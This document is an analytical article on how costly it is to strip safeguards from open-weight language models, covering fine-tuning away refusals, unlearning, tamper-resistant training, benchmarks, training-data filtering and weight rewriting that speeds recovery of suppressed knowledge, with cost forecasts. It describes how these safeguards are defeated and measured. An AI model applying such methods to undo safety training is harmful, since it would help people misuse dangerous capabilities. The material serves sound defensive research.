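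Labour matters more for the largest models. K3 takes up about a hundred times as much memory as a $400 laptop might have (16 GB). Altering it requires getting sixteen processors in two machines to work together, and even running the original model wasn't straightforward at first. The user who got it running on sixteen H200s reports that one of the two programs he tried failed with a memory bug, and that most of the official instructions assumed newer hardware. vLLM supported K3 on the day the model was released, but only through a prepared software package, because K3 depended on several unreleased components.

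This kind of difficulty tends to shrink as people fix bugs and publish instructions, but it comes back with the next unusual model. Solving it can easily cost more than the computing. If a specialist charges $100 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $800, about sixty times the cost of renting hardware for the training run on K3. For a small model that software can alter automatically, the labor cost is close to zero.

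Most people who want an altered model can download one that someone else has made and rely on other users' reports of how well it works. If the model cost $1,000 to make and a thousand people used it, the cost would work out to a dollar per user. For people who download a model, the relevant costs are those of storing and running it.

### Running the altered model

Running costs are harder to share. A small altered model runs on a computer its user already owns and costs only the electricity. Seven companies offered the original K3 at its release, most charging $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. They can charge so little because many customers use the same processors at once. Someone with a private altered copy has to pay for all the processors, however little they use them.

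vLLM measured up to 370 tokens per second for a single user on sixteen GB300s, which comes to 1.3 million tokens an hour. If these rent for about as much as B300s, the user pays $149 an hour, or $112 per million tokens. That is more than seven times the shared price. The difference hardly matters to a person with a few questions, who could rent eight B300s for an hour for $75. It matters a lot for tasks that keep the model working for days, or for anyone who wants it permanently available.

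Some of the most worrying uses require long runs of the model, and better adapters do not make those runs cheaper. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. They allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. At hosted prices, an attempt that used the whole allowance would cost between $300, if every token were charged as input, and $1,500, if every token were charged as output, before any discounts. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying, so the testers didn't need to remove them, and the only computing cost was running the model.

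## Safeguards built to make removal expensive

Developers can try to build a model that takes more training to alter, though they can't control the price of processors. How much this helps depends on whether they teach the model to refuse questions about a subject or keep it from learning the subject at all.

Training a model to refuse requests leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Refusal is a general behavior, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can weaken it across many kinds of request. Facts don't carry over in this way. Training a model on the dose of one drug doesn't teach it the dose of another, so restoring a missing subject requires finding text that covers it and training on all of that text. This should take more computation than weakening refusal, and much more work to prepare the examples.

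Unlearning trains a model to stop producing what it learned about a subject during pretraining. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a little more training gets the model to produce it again. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of fine-tuning steps have consistently been enough to undo both refusal training and unlearning.

### How researchers measure resistance

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a safeguard withstands before the behaviour or knowledge it suppresses returns. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it as a number of training steps:

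τ(θ, A) = the first step t at which L(θₜ) ≤ ε

Here θ is the released model, A is one particular attack on it, and θₜ is the model after t steps of that attack. L is the model's average error on the suppressed material, and ε is a stated level of error at which the material counts as recovered. The resistance to a family of attacks is the smallest τ among them, because an attacker can pick the fastest.

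A safeguard's resistance, like removal cost, is a minimum over all procedures, so a safeguard that withstands twenty attacks may still break quickly under the twenty-first. A published resistance figure therefore holds only for the attacks the researchers tried.

Steps are also an imprecise unit, since one step can process any amount of text. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* had 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or about 30,500 tokens per step. Another team could process the same text in 1,000 steps, each ten times as large. Counting tokens avoids this problem but ignores the size of the model, while counting FLOP accounts for both the amount of text and model size. Other researchers fix the length of the attack and report the model's score at the end, which shows whether the safeguard lasted that long but not when it would fail.

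Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred training steps in other teams' tests. One step can process many examples, so the gap is smaller than it appears from the raw numbers. It is still a good reason to wait for an outside test before believing a developer's resistance figure.

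### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made tampering part of the training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how far the safeguard has failed in the copy. It then adjusts the original's weights in the direction that would have made the attack less successful, and repeats the whole cycle up to 750 times. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

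λ₁ · (average of L_attacked(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

L_attacked is high when the attack has succeeded, and L_keep is high when the original has lost ordinary ability. The two λs weight these terms. It may not be feasible to calculate exactly how a change to the original would affect the copy 64 steps later, so the program treats the change as if it carried over unaltered.

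The choice of L_attacked matters a lot. Henderson and colleagues earlier tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the same, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens, which eventually blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

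They tested the method on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. They attacked each defended model in 24 or 26 ways, mostly for 500 steps, and averaged the scores. The table compares TAR with LLMU, the unlearning method that best resisted the attacks among the alternatives to TAR.

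| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | LLMU, after attack | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After most attacks, the TAR models still scored close to chance. But TAR also lowered their general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. The biosecurity model lost 19% of that score, almost twice the loss that TamperBench allows an attacker to cause.

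An average over attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's resistance was uneven against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and against some learning rates not used in its training. The weakness against parameter-efficient fine-tuning matters because low-rank adapters, which are one such method, are the cheapest common way to fine-tune a model.

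TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model. Its conversation score had also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3. The refusal version had only 100 rounds of training and the knowledge version had 750, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the difference is what one would expect if refusals are easier to undo.

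### What TamperBench found

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because researchers were evaluating each new defence with their own choice of attacks and tests. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each model and type of attack, they ran 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their 10% limit on lost ability. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer is.

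All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under their worst attacks. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained with special defences. The TAR version did best, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

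Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with about 8 billion parameters:

| Defence | Effect on average harm after malicious attacks | Effect on ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | within 0.04 of the undefended model, on two of the three base models | varies |
| TAR | from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, none on the other two | varies |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | harm still at least 0.70 on Llama models | MMLU-Pro falls from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 on Llama models |

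Some defences worked against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps with mostly harmless examples. With its settings tuned, Booster reduced one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences this way, and neither kept the score below 0.82 against the full attack. Several of these defences were designed for a weaker attacker, such as a customer of a fine-tuning service, so they may still be useful in that setting.

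Larger models were not better protected either. In a smaller set of tests, the same attack brought the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

TamperBench measures how harmful a model can become, but not the minimum computation needed to make it that harmful. A defence could in principle double the cost of removal and still fail the benchmark. However, at about 17 cents for a run like Volkov's, forty runs would cost only about $7, so a defence that fails somewhere in a search of that size has not made removal expensive.

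### Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining

TamperBench didn't test models that never learned the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained several, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Before training, they removed documents about biology with possible military or terrorist uses. A quick search flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version of the filter deleted every flagged document, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The checking took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

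The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material. They report substantial resistance through all 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as much training as the unlearning methods they compared withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

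O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because it was delicate and required a lot of computation, and because other teams had found that it garbled the models' writing. They also tried adding false biology to the training text, on the theory that a misinformed model would be even harder to correct. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. They suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

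Full fine-tuning of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6N formula. That is roughly 340 times the compute estimated earlier for Volkov's removal of refusals from a model of similar size, but only 0.06% of the compute used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost less than $160 at the November median rental price.

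They accept that this isn't much and expect the main obstacle to be the training text, since compiling material on a truly dangerous subject takes experts. This seems right for whoever does it first, but others could then reuse the material, as with the examples for removing refusals.

Filtered models can still use the missing knowledge when a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well because they could read and reason about the passage without having learned the subject. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the passages, but fine-tuning removed that protection, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A user who already has the right passage may not need much help from a model. Casper and colleagues note that nobody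 has directly tested how much a lack of background knowledge hurts a large model's ability to find and use such text in realistic work.

Filtering training data doesn't seem to make refusals harder to remove either. O'Brien and colleagues attacked another team's models, which had been trained on text with toxic and harmful content filtered out, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. They report that the effect of filtering can last when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it targets general behaviour or a very narrow topic. They also cite evidence that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model,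 so the result depends on how developers filter the data.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A model trained on filtered text can still learn some of the removed subject from the text that remains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore added a second measure. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model slightly worse at predicting them. The ordinary steps repaired much of the damage this did to the model's performance on other subjects.

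They measured resistance by fine-tuning each finished model on medical papers until its prediction error on such papers matched that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many tokens this took. The last column is DETER's figure divided by the number of pretraining tokens, about 20 per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens, filtering alone | Tokens, DETER | DETER ÷ filtering | DETER's extra error on general text | Share of pretraining tokens |
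| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 | 0.06 | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 | 0.03 | 0.010% |

DETER reduced general ability only slightly. At the largest size, its error on general text was 0.03 higher than with filtering alone and 0.01 higher than with no filtering. Ability in biology fell more, because biology overlaps with medicine. Stronger suppression increased resistance up to a point, after which resistance barely rose while general ability kept falling.

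DETER's advantage over filtering also grew with model size, from threefold to twentyfold. Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the four rows aren't strictly comparable. But they also varied suppression strength at each size in separate runs on models of up to 521 million parameters, and larger models were again more resistant for the same loss of general ability.

The last column is less encouraging. Although resistance grew quickly relative to filtering, it grew more slowly than the amount of pretraining. From the smallest model to the largest, the tokens needed to restore medical knowledge rose about fivefold, while the tokens used in pretraining rose ninefold.

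Fine-tuning the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an A100 at 40% of its peak speed finishes in under two minutes. If renting the A100 costs $2 an hour, DETER raised the computing cost from less than one cent to about six cents. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small and that every model they tested reached the target.

The token counts in *DETER* and *Deep Ignorance* aren't directly comparable, because the two projects used different tests, subjects and model sizes. In *DETER*, fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens undid the filtering, while *Deep Ignorance* reported resistance up to 305 million. Glarou and Jaggi counted recovery as complete when the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did, and some of that skill is just vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Recovery took longer in *DETER*'s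 own factual tests, where the suppressed 1.03-billion-parameter model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one after fine-tuning on about 16 million tokens.

### Whether missing information guarantees slow recovery

Rosati and colleagues argue that filtering does not guarantee protection against fine-tuning, even though the model seems to have nothing left to recover. How much a model reveals when it is released is a separate property from how quickly training can change it.

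One of their examples needs only two weights. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so that its output is abx, and the behaviour someone wants to restore is an output equal to x. Consider two releases:

- With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the right answer. But changing a changes the output directly, and a single training step of size 1 sets a to 1. The behaviour is back.
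- With a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0. A small change to a does nothing, because b multiplies it by zero, and a small change to b does nothing for the same reason. Both gradients are zero and training never gets started.

Neither release contains any information about the task, yet one recovers in a single step while the other never recovers by this method. The difference comes from how the output responds to small changes in the weights, which Rosati and colleagues call the geometry of optimization.

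The same thing happens when a model does have something to output. The weights a = 2, b = 3 and the weights a = 1, b = 6 both multiply the input by 6, so no test of the outputs can distinguish them. But changing a has twice the effect in the second version, so training proceeds differently. The weights of large language models can also be changed without affecting any output, and some of these changes make later training faster. An attacker can make such a change first, so any guarantee based only on the information in a model has to hold for the fastest-training version of it.

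How little a model seems to know at release is a poor guide to how much training it takes to restore the knowledge. *DETER*'s figures support this, although Glarou and Jaggi were studying something else. Before any attack, a 521-million-parameter model with ordinary unlearning did slightly worse on medical questions than the DETER model. Yet attacking it took only 1.4 times as many tokens as attacking a model with filtering alone, while attacking the DETER model took 14 times as many.

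Rosati and colleagues then retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered versions for 293 steps, with and without rewriting the weights in a way that left the outputs unchanged. The table gives the percentage of biology questions each model answered correctly, averaged over three runs, and the median number of steps to reach 60% on the training questions.

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions | Steps to 60% |
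| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to train faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to train slower | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

The rewriting costs very little, and it erased the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had learned everything in the original text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give "little to no" tamper resistance after accounting for such rewriting.

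The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. The held-out questions are the better test of whether a model has regained a subject, because it can't have memorised their answers. On those questions, the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6, but with only three runs that each varied by several points, it is hard to tell whether the remaining gap is real. The comparison is also between a filtered model that has been sped up and an unfiltered one that hasn't. If the same trick speeds up both, filtering may keep more of its advantage.

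The attack was also different and much shorter, at 293 steps compared with 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues had found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of this biology test, so a model can gain points by learning patterns in how the questions are written. The mathematics covers plain gradient descent, and Rosati and colleagues say other training methods need their own analysis, including Adam, the usual choice for fine-tuning.

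In their discussion, they make a more modest claim. They say filtering can still slow an attack, and object only to treating missing information as proof that it will. This claim is much better supported, because the two-weight example is enough to show that missing information isn't proof. A developer who has filtered a model can therefore report how long it withstood the attacks tried so far, and should include attacks that rewrite the weights first.

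### Whether defenders have raised the cost faster than others have lowered it

No published defence makes refusals expensive to remove, holds up in outside testing and leaves the model useful. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences since 2023, but those that Hossain and colleagues tested either left models about as easy to misuse as before or badly damaged their abilities. The reported hardware time needed to remove refusals fell sharply from 2023 to 2024, partly because experimenters chose to use less.

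Defenders have probably made removal somewhat harder where the safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. If the *Deep Ignorance* result held in full, filtering would have raised the computation needed to make a small model produce dangerous biology by a factor of more than 300, which is comparable to the reported fall in the cost of removing refusals from 2023 to 2024. The October critique makes it unclear how much of that increase would remain under a better attack. An attacker also has to collect text to train on, and the cost of that doesn't depend on the form of the weights, so this part of the barrier is sturdier, at least until someone shares the text.

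Filtering and suppression happen during pretraining, so they can't raise the fixed-model cost of models that developers have already released. Someone who wants help with a dangerous subject can also choose a different model. If one developer filters its training text and another releases an equally capable model without filtering, that person can fine-tune whichever costs less.

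## Extrapolating the cost

A simple formula gives a rough forecast of what removing a model's safeguards will cost in later years:

C(t) = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ ÷ gᵗ

C₀ is today's removal cost for a model with N₀ parameters, and C(t) is the removal cost after t years for a target model with N parameters. The exponent k describes how cost grows with size. Removal from a model ten times as large costs ten times as much if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

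The last term, g, is the factor by which the computing cost falls each year. It combines how much more arithmetic a dollar buys with how much less arithmetic the job takes. If removal costs $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters, k is 1 and g is 1.4, then removal for a model with 70 billion parameters would cost $2,000 today and $2,000 ÷ 1.4³ ≈ $729 in three years. The formula covers only computing, not labour or training examples.

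### What a safeguard would need to last three years

The formula combines two steps of a calculation in the Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. The author takes C₀ from the longest attack on the filtered models described in the previous section, putting it at about $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The author then asks what would keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, to allow time for other defences.

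The post uses two values of g. With g = 1.4, an estimate for better hardware alone, costs fall 2.7-fold in three years. With g = 4.2, which adds a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, they fall 74-fold. If removing a safeguard must still cost $10,000 after three years, removing it today would have to cost about $27,000 in the first case and about $740,000 in the second.

A large model could get there with a weaker safeguard if cost grows fast enough with size. For 70 billion parameters and g = 1.4, the condition is

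200 × 10ᵏ ÷ 2.744 ≥ 10,000

so 10ᵏ has to be at least 137, and k at least 2.1. The table gives the smallest k that works for this and other cases.

| Cost today at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, g = 1.4 | 70 billion, g = 4.2 | 700 billion, g = 1.4 | 700 billion, g = 4.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

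If the cost of removal grows in proportion to model size (k = 1), a safeguard that costs $200 to remove at 7 billion parameters falls short in all four cases, though only narrowly in one. The author suspects that k may be below 1 for many safeguards, because larger models learn from fewer examples and can infer a missing subject from related ones.

The $200 figure could be too low or too high. It pays for an attack that largely failed against the filtered models, so restoring all of the knowledge that way would cost more. Rewriting the weights first, as Rosati and colleagues did, might lower the cost. The $10,000 threshold is also a judgement, and the author concedes that it may not deter someone who can afford to make a biological weapon in a laboratory.

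### Training from scratch as a ceiling

If fine-tuning a model costs more than training an equivalent one from scratch, an attacker with enough skill will train the equivalent model. The post's author therefore treats the cost of pretraining as the upper limit on how expensive any safeguard can make an attack. The author says the real limit is probably lower, because an attacker needs only the training text relevant to the misuse.

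The post's example is Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters that predicts DNA sequences instead of words and cost an estimated $10 million to train. At g = 1.4, the cost of training an equivalent model stays above $100,000 for more than 13 years. At g = 4.2, the author says that cost drops below $100,000 in about four years and below $10,000 in about six. The formula gives 3.2 and 4.8 years, which slightly strengthens the argument.

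The same calculation gives a much lower ceiling for the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models. Pretraining one on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which costs roughly $100,000 on A100s at $2 an hour and 40% of peak speed. A perfect safeguard could therefore raise the cost of altering such a model to about 500 times today's $200. At g = 4.2, even with that safeguard, the cost would fall below $10,000 in less than two years.

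The ceiling also limits k. Developers usually increase the training text along with the number of parameters, so pretraining a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computation. Removal cost can grow faster than pretraining cost only until it reaches the ceiling. With k at 3.6, a safeguard that costs $200 to remove at 7 billion parameters would reach the ceiling at about 370 billion. Beyond that size, k could be no more than 2.

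### How fast cost grows with size

For ordinary safety training of dense models, k should be about 1, because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In Volkov's Llama 3 runs, the larger model had 8.75 times as many parameters and took nine times as long, which gives k = 1.01. His faster methods took 1 minute on the smaller model and 30 minutes on the larger one, which gives k = 1.6. Two models are too few to tell whether 1.6 reflects a general pattern or just how well his software suited each size.

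For mixture-of-experts models, N should be the number of active parameters if arithmetic accounts for most of the cost, and the total number of parameters if memory does, as is the case for the largest models.

The forum post's author knew of no published measurement of k for any tamper-resistant safeguard. Glarou and Jaggi's later results on medical knowledge allow a first estimate. Multiplying the number of tokens needed to undo each safeguard by the size of the model gives the amount of arithmetic required. Comparing this amount for their smallest and largest models gives k of about 0.9 for filtering alone and 1.8 for filtering with suppression. For their finer filter, which removes individual medical words instead of whole documents, k is about 1.2.

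So the difficulty of removing at least one safeguard grows faster than model size. But the estimate for suppression varies from 1.3 to 2.4 depending on which neighbouring sizes are compared, and the largest model tested has only 1 billion parameters.

A high k adds little protection if C₀ is tiny. Undoing suppression in the 1-billion-parameter model cost about six cents. Extrapolating to 700 billion parameters with k = 1.8 gives a cost of roughly $6,000 today and $2,000 in three years at g = 1.4. Changing k by 0.2 changes both estimates by a factor of almost four, because they are for a model 700 times larger than the last one measured.

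### The algorithmic rate comes from pretraining

The forum post's threefold rate of algorithmic progress is for pretraining, and estimates of that rate vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Ho and colleagues first placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using scores from 38 tests. Within a family of models trained by the same recipe, the larger ones used more computation and scored higher, so the researchers could estimate how much ability rises with computation. On average, it rose by 0.168 units each time computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Leading models also improved by 0.297 units a year for reasons other than extra computation. Matching a year of that improvement through computation alone would require multiplying computation by e raised to the power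 0.297 ÷ 0.168, which is about 6.

The 0.168 figure is the weak point. It comes from three families of Llama models, with four models in each, and the estimates range from a 4-fold yearly fall in the computation needed for Llama 2 to a 20-fold fall for Llama 3.1. The central estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold when the team looked at the most efficiently trained models instead of the most capable ones.

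Compounding such a rate over three years magnifies the disagreement. Combined with hardware progress of 1.4-fold a year, the range from 1 to 50 means that costs could fall by a factor of anywhere from 2.7 to 343,000. The central estimate gives a factor of about 590, eight times the forum post's 74.

None of these numbers has much to do with altering a finished model, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why. It starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed the main innovations from small models, measured the effect, and added what other studies had found, but they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain works out to about 2.5 times a year, and a 100-fold gain to about 1.5 times.

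Their explanation is that some innovations help more as computation increases. Measured on a logarithmic scale, two changes made up 88% of the gains they could account for at 2023 levels of computation. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Someone who fine-tunes a released model can use neither change, because the developer has already fixed its design and finished pretraining it. The fine-tuning also takes little compute. Volkov's five-minute run used about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the earlier estimate, near the bottom of the range where Gundlach and colleagues fitted their trends. Their experiments trained models from scratch, so they don't measure progress in fine-tuning, but they do give reason to doubt that a rate estimated from the largest training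 runs applies to the smallest.

The pretraining rate does apply to the cost ceiling, which is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch. It also affects people who don't mind which model they use, because they can switch to a smaller one of equal ability.

Even there, it overstates the fall in cost. If a threefold saving in computation comes equally from fewer parameters and less training text, the new model has 1 ÷ √3, or 58%, as many parameters as the old one. A fine-tuning job of fixed length then becomes 1.7 times cheaper each year instead of 3 times, or about 2.4 times cheaper after including hardware progress of 1.4 times a year.

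*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell even faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This is the price of running models, so it is relevant to the cost of using an altered model rather than the cost of altering one.

There is no published yearly rate for altering a fixed model, since Volkov's trend from 2022 to 2024 mixes different models and jobs. A cautious forecast would use only the hardware term and allow for an occasional sudden drop in cost when someone finds a better method.

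### Rents can rise

The hardware term is better founded, but it measures something slightly different from what an attacker pays. Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar from a processor's inflation-adjusted purchase price at release, including its share of the server cost. Most people who need a large processor for a few hours rent one, and rental prices rise during shortages. The forum post gives Epoch AI's figure for growth in performance per dollar as 1.4 times a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes 1.3.

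In 2025, rents fell roughly as the formula assumes. The price of a one-year H100 contract reached a low of $1.70 an hour that October. By March 2026 it had risen to $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis, though most observers had expected it to keep falling as newer processors arrived. List prices then rose too. IntuitionLabs, which compares H100 rents across providers, found that Lambda charged $3.99 an hour in October 2026, up from $2.99 in 2025.

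Rental prices for other processors rose faster. In the year up to October 2026, they rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to figures from the data firm Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing long rentals of the H100's generation were paying up to twice their original rate.

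If the rent on an H100 rises by 35%, a job that takes the same time costs 35% more, and g for that year is 1 ÷ 1.35 = 0.74. An attacker can avoid some of the increase by moving to a newer processor, but those became more expensive too. The rise may not last, since SpaceX cut its rental rates for Nvidia's Blackwell generation by up to 35%, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026). Prices can evidently rise or fall by a third within a year, which is about the size of the gain expected from a year of hardware progress.

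The choice of index matters about as much. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one measure, while advertised rates had a median of $3.53 on another. Someone who used advertised rates one year and completed rentals the next would find a 22% fall even if neither had changed.

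### Volkov's forecast for 2025

In 2024, Volkov forecast that removal would become a further 2 to 10 times cheaper in 2025. That would cut his five-minute run on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes, and his one-minute run with newer methods to between 6 and 30 seconds.

The 2025 figures are all higher. *Token Buncher* reports 110 minutes of processor time, and *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports up to 24 minutes. But neither team repeated Volkov's test or tried to beat his time, so their slower runs can't refute his forecast, although a single fast run could have confirmed it.

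Faster hardware could also make the forecast come true without any progress in methods, but only if cost is measured in processor time rather than dollars. On paper, an H200 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100, so Volkov's five-minute A100 job should take about 95 seconds on an H200, well within the forecast range. But at $4.61 an hour for the H200 and $2 for the A100, the price would fall only from 17 cents to 12, a factor of 1.4.

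So the forecast can't be scored. It would have needed a named model, a target for refusals, a unit, and someone prepared to run the test at the end of 2025. The answer mattered little for a small model anyway, because cutting a one-minute job to six seconds saves three cents.

### Three scenarios

The following estimates look three years ahead and cover only the hardware bill.

**An unprotected fixed model.** Removing refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes 45 minutes on an A100, which costs $1.50 at $2 an hour. If GPU rental prices stay level and nobody finds a better method, it will still cost $1.50 in three years. If hardware progress cuts the cost by a factor of 1.4 a year, it will cost 55 cents by then, and at the forum post's faster rate, 2 cents. If rental prices rise by 35% and stay there, it will cost $2.03. Anyone who could afford the lowest of these costs could easily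 afford the highest.

**The open frontier.** The extrapolation starts from $590, the price of renting sixteen H200s for eight hours to alter Kimi K3. That cost depends on the total number of parameters, so k is about 1, and the future cost depends mainly on how much larger the best open model becomes.

| Growth in the size of the best open model | Parameters after three years | Cost if rents per gigabyte stay level | Cost if they fall 1.4-fold a year |
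| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.8 trillion | $590 | $215 |
| Doubles each year | 22 trillion | $4,700 | $1,700 |
| Triples each year | 76 trillion | $15,900 | $5,800 |

Model size roughly tripled between Kimi K2 and K3, but three more years of tripling would produce a model that few organisations could run. Mistral Large 4 is smaller than K3, so the top row is at least as believable as the bottom one. The level-rent column is the safer of the two, because memory hasn't become cheaper the way arithmetic has. On these assumptions, the cost of fine-tuning a frontier model is more likely to rise than fall if models keep growing, but a small company could afford it in every case.

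**A protected model.** This extrapolation starts from the forum post's figure of $200 for a 7-billion-parameter model that never learned the dangerous subject. The two values of k come from Glarou and Jaggi's measurements of filtering and suppression.

| Parameters | k | Cost today | In three years, g = 1.4 | In three years, g = 4.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 0.9 | $1,600 | $580 | $21 |
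| 70 billion | 1.8 | $12,600 | $4,600 | $170 |
| 700 billion | 0.9 | $12,600 | $4,600 | $170 |
| 700 billion | 1.8 | $796,000 | $290,000 | $10,700 |

Only the last row stays above $10,000, and it describes a safeguard that nobody has built. It combines the starting cost of one method with the growth rate of another method, which cost six cents to undo at 1 billion parameters. For filtering alone, the relevant rows are those with k = 0.9. They suggest that a very large filtered model might cost more than $10,000 to restore today, and that the cost would drop below that within a year or so.

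The column for g = 1.4 seems more reasonable for a model that is already public. A single new attack could still lower the cost more than years of falling hardware prices, and the formula can't predict one.

### Measurements that would show a trend

A trustworthy estimate of g would require repeating the same test every year. Testers would measure the fixed-model cost on a fixed panel, perhaps two ordinary safety-trained models of different sizes, one filtered model, and its unfiltered twin for comparison. Each year, they would also test the most capable open model available to measure the frontier cost.

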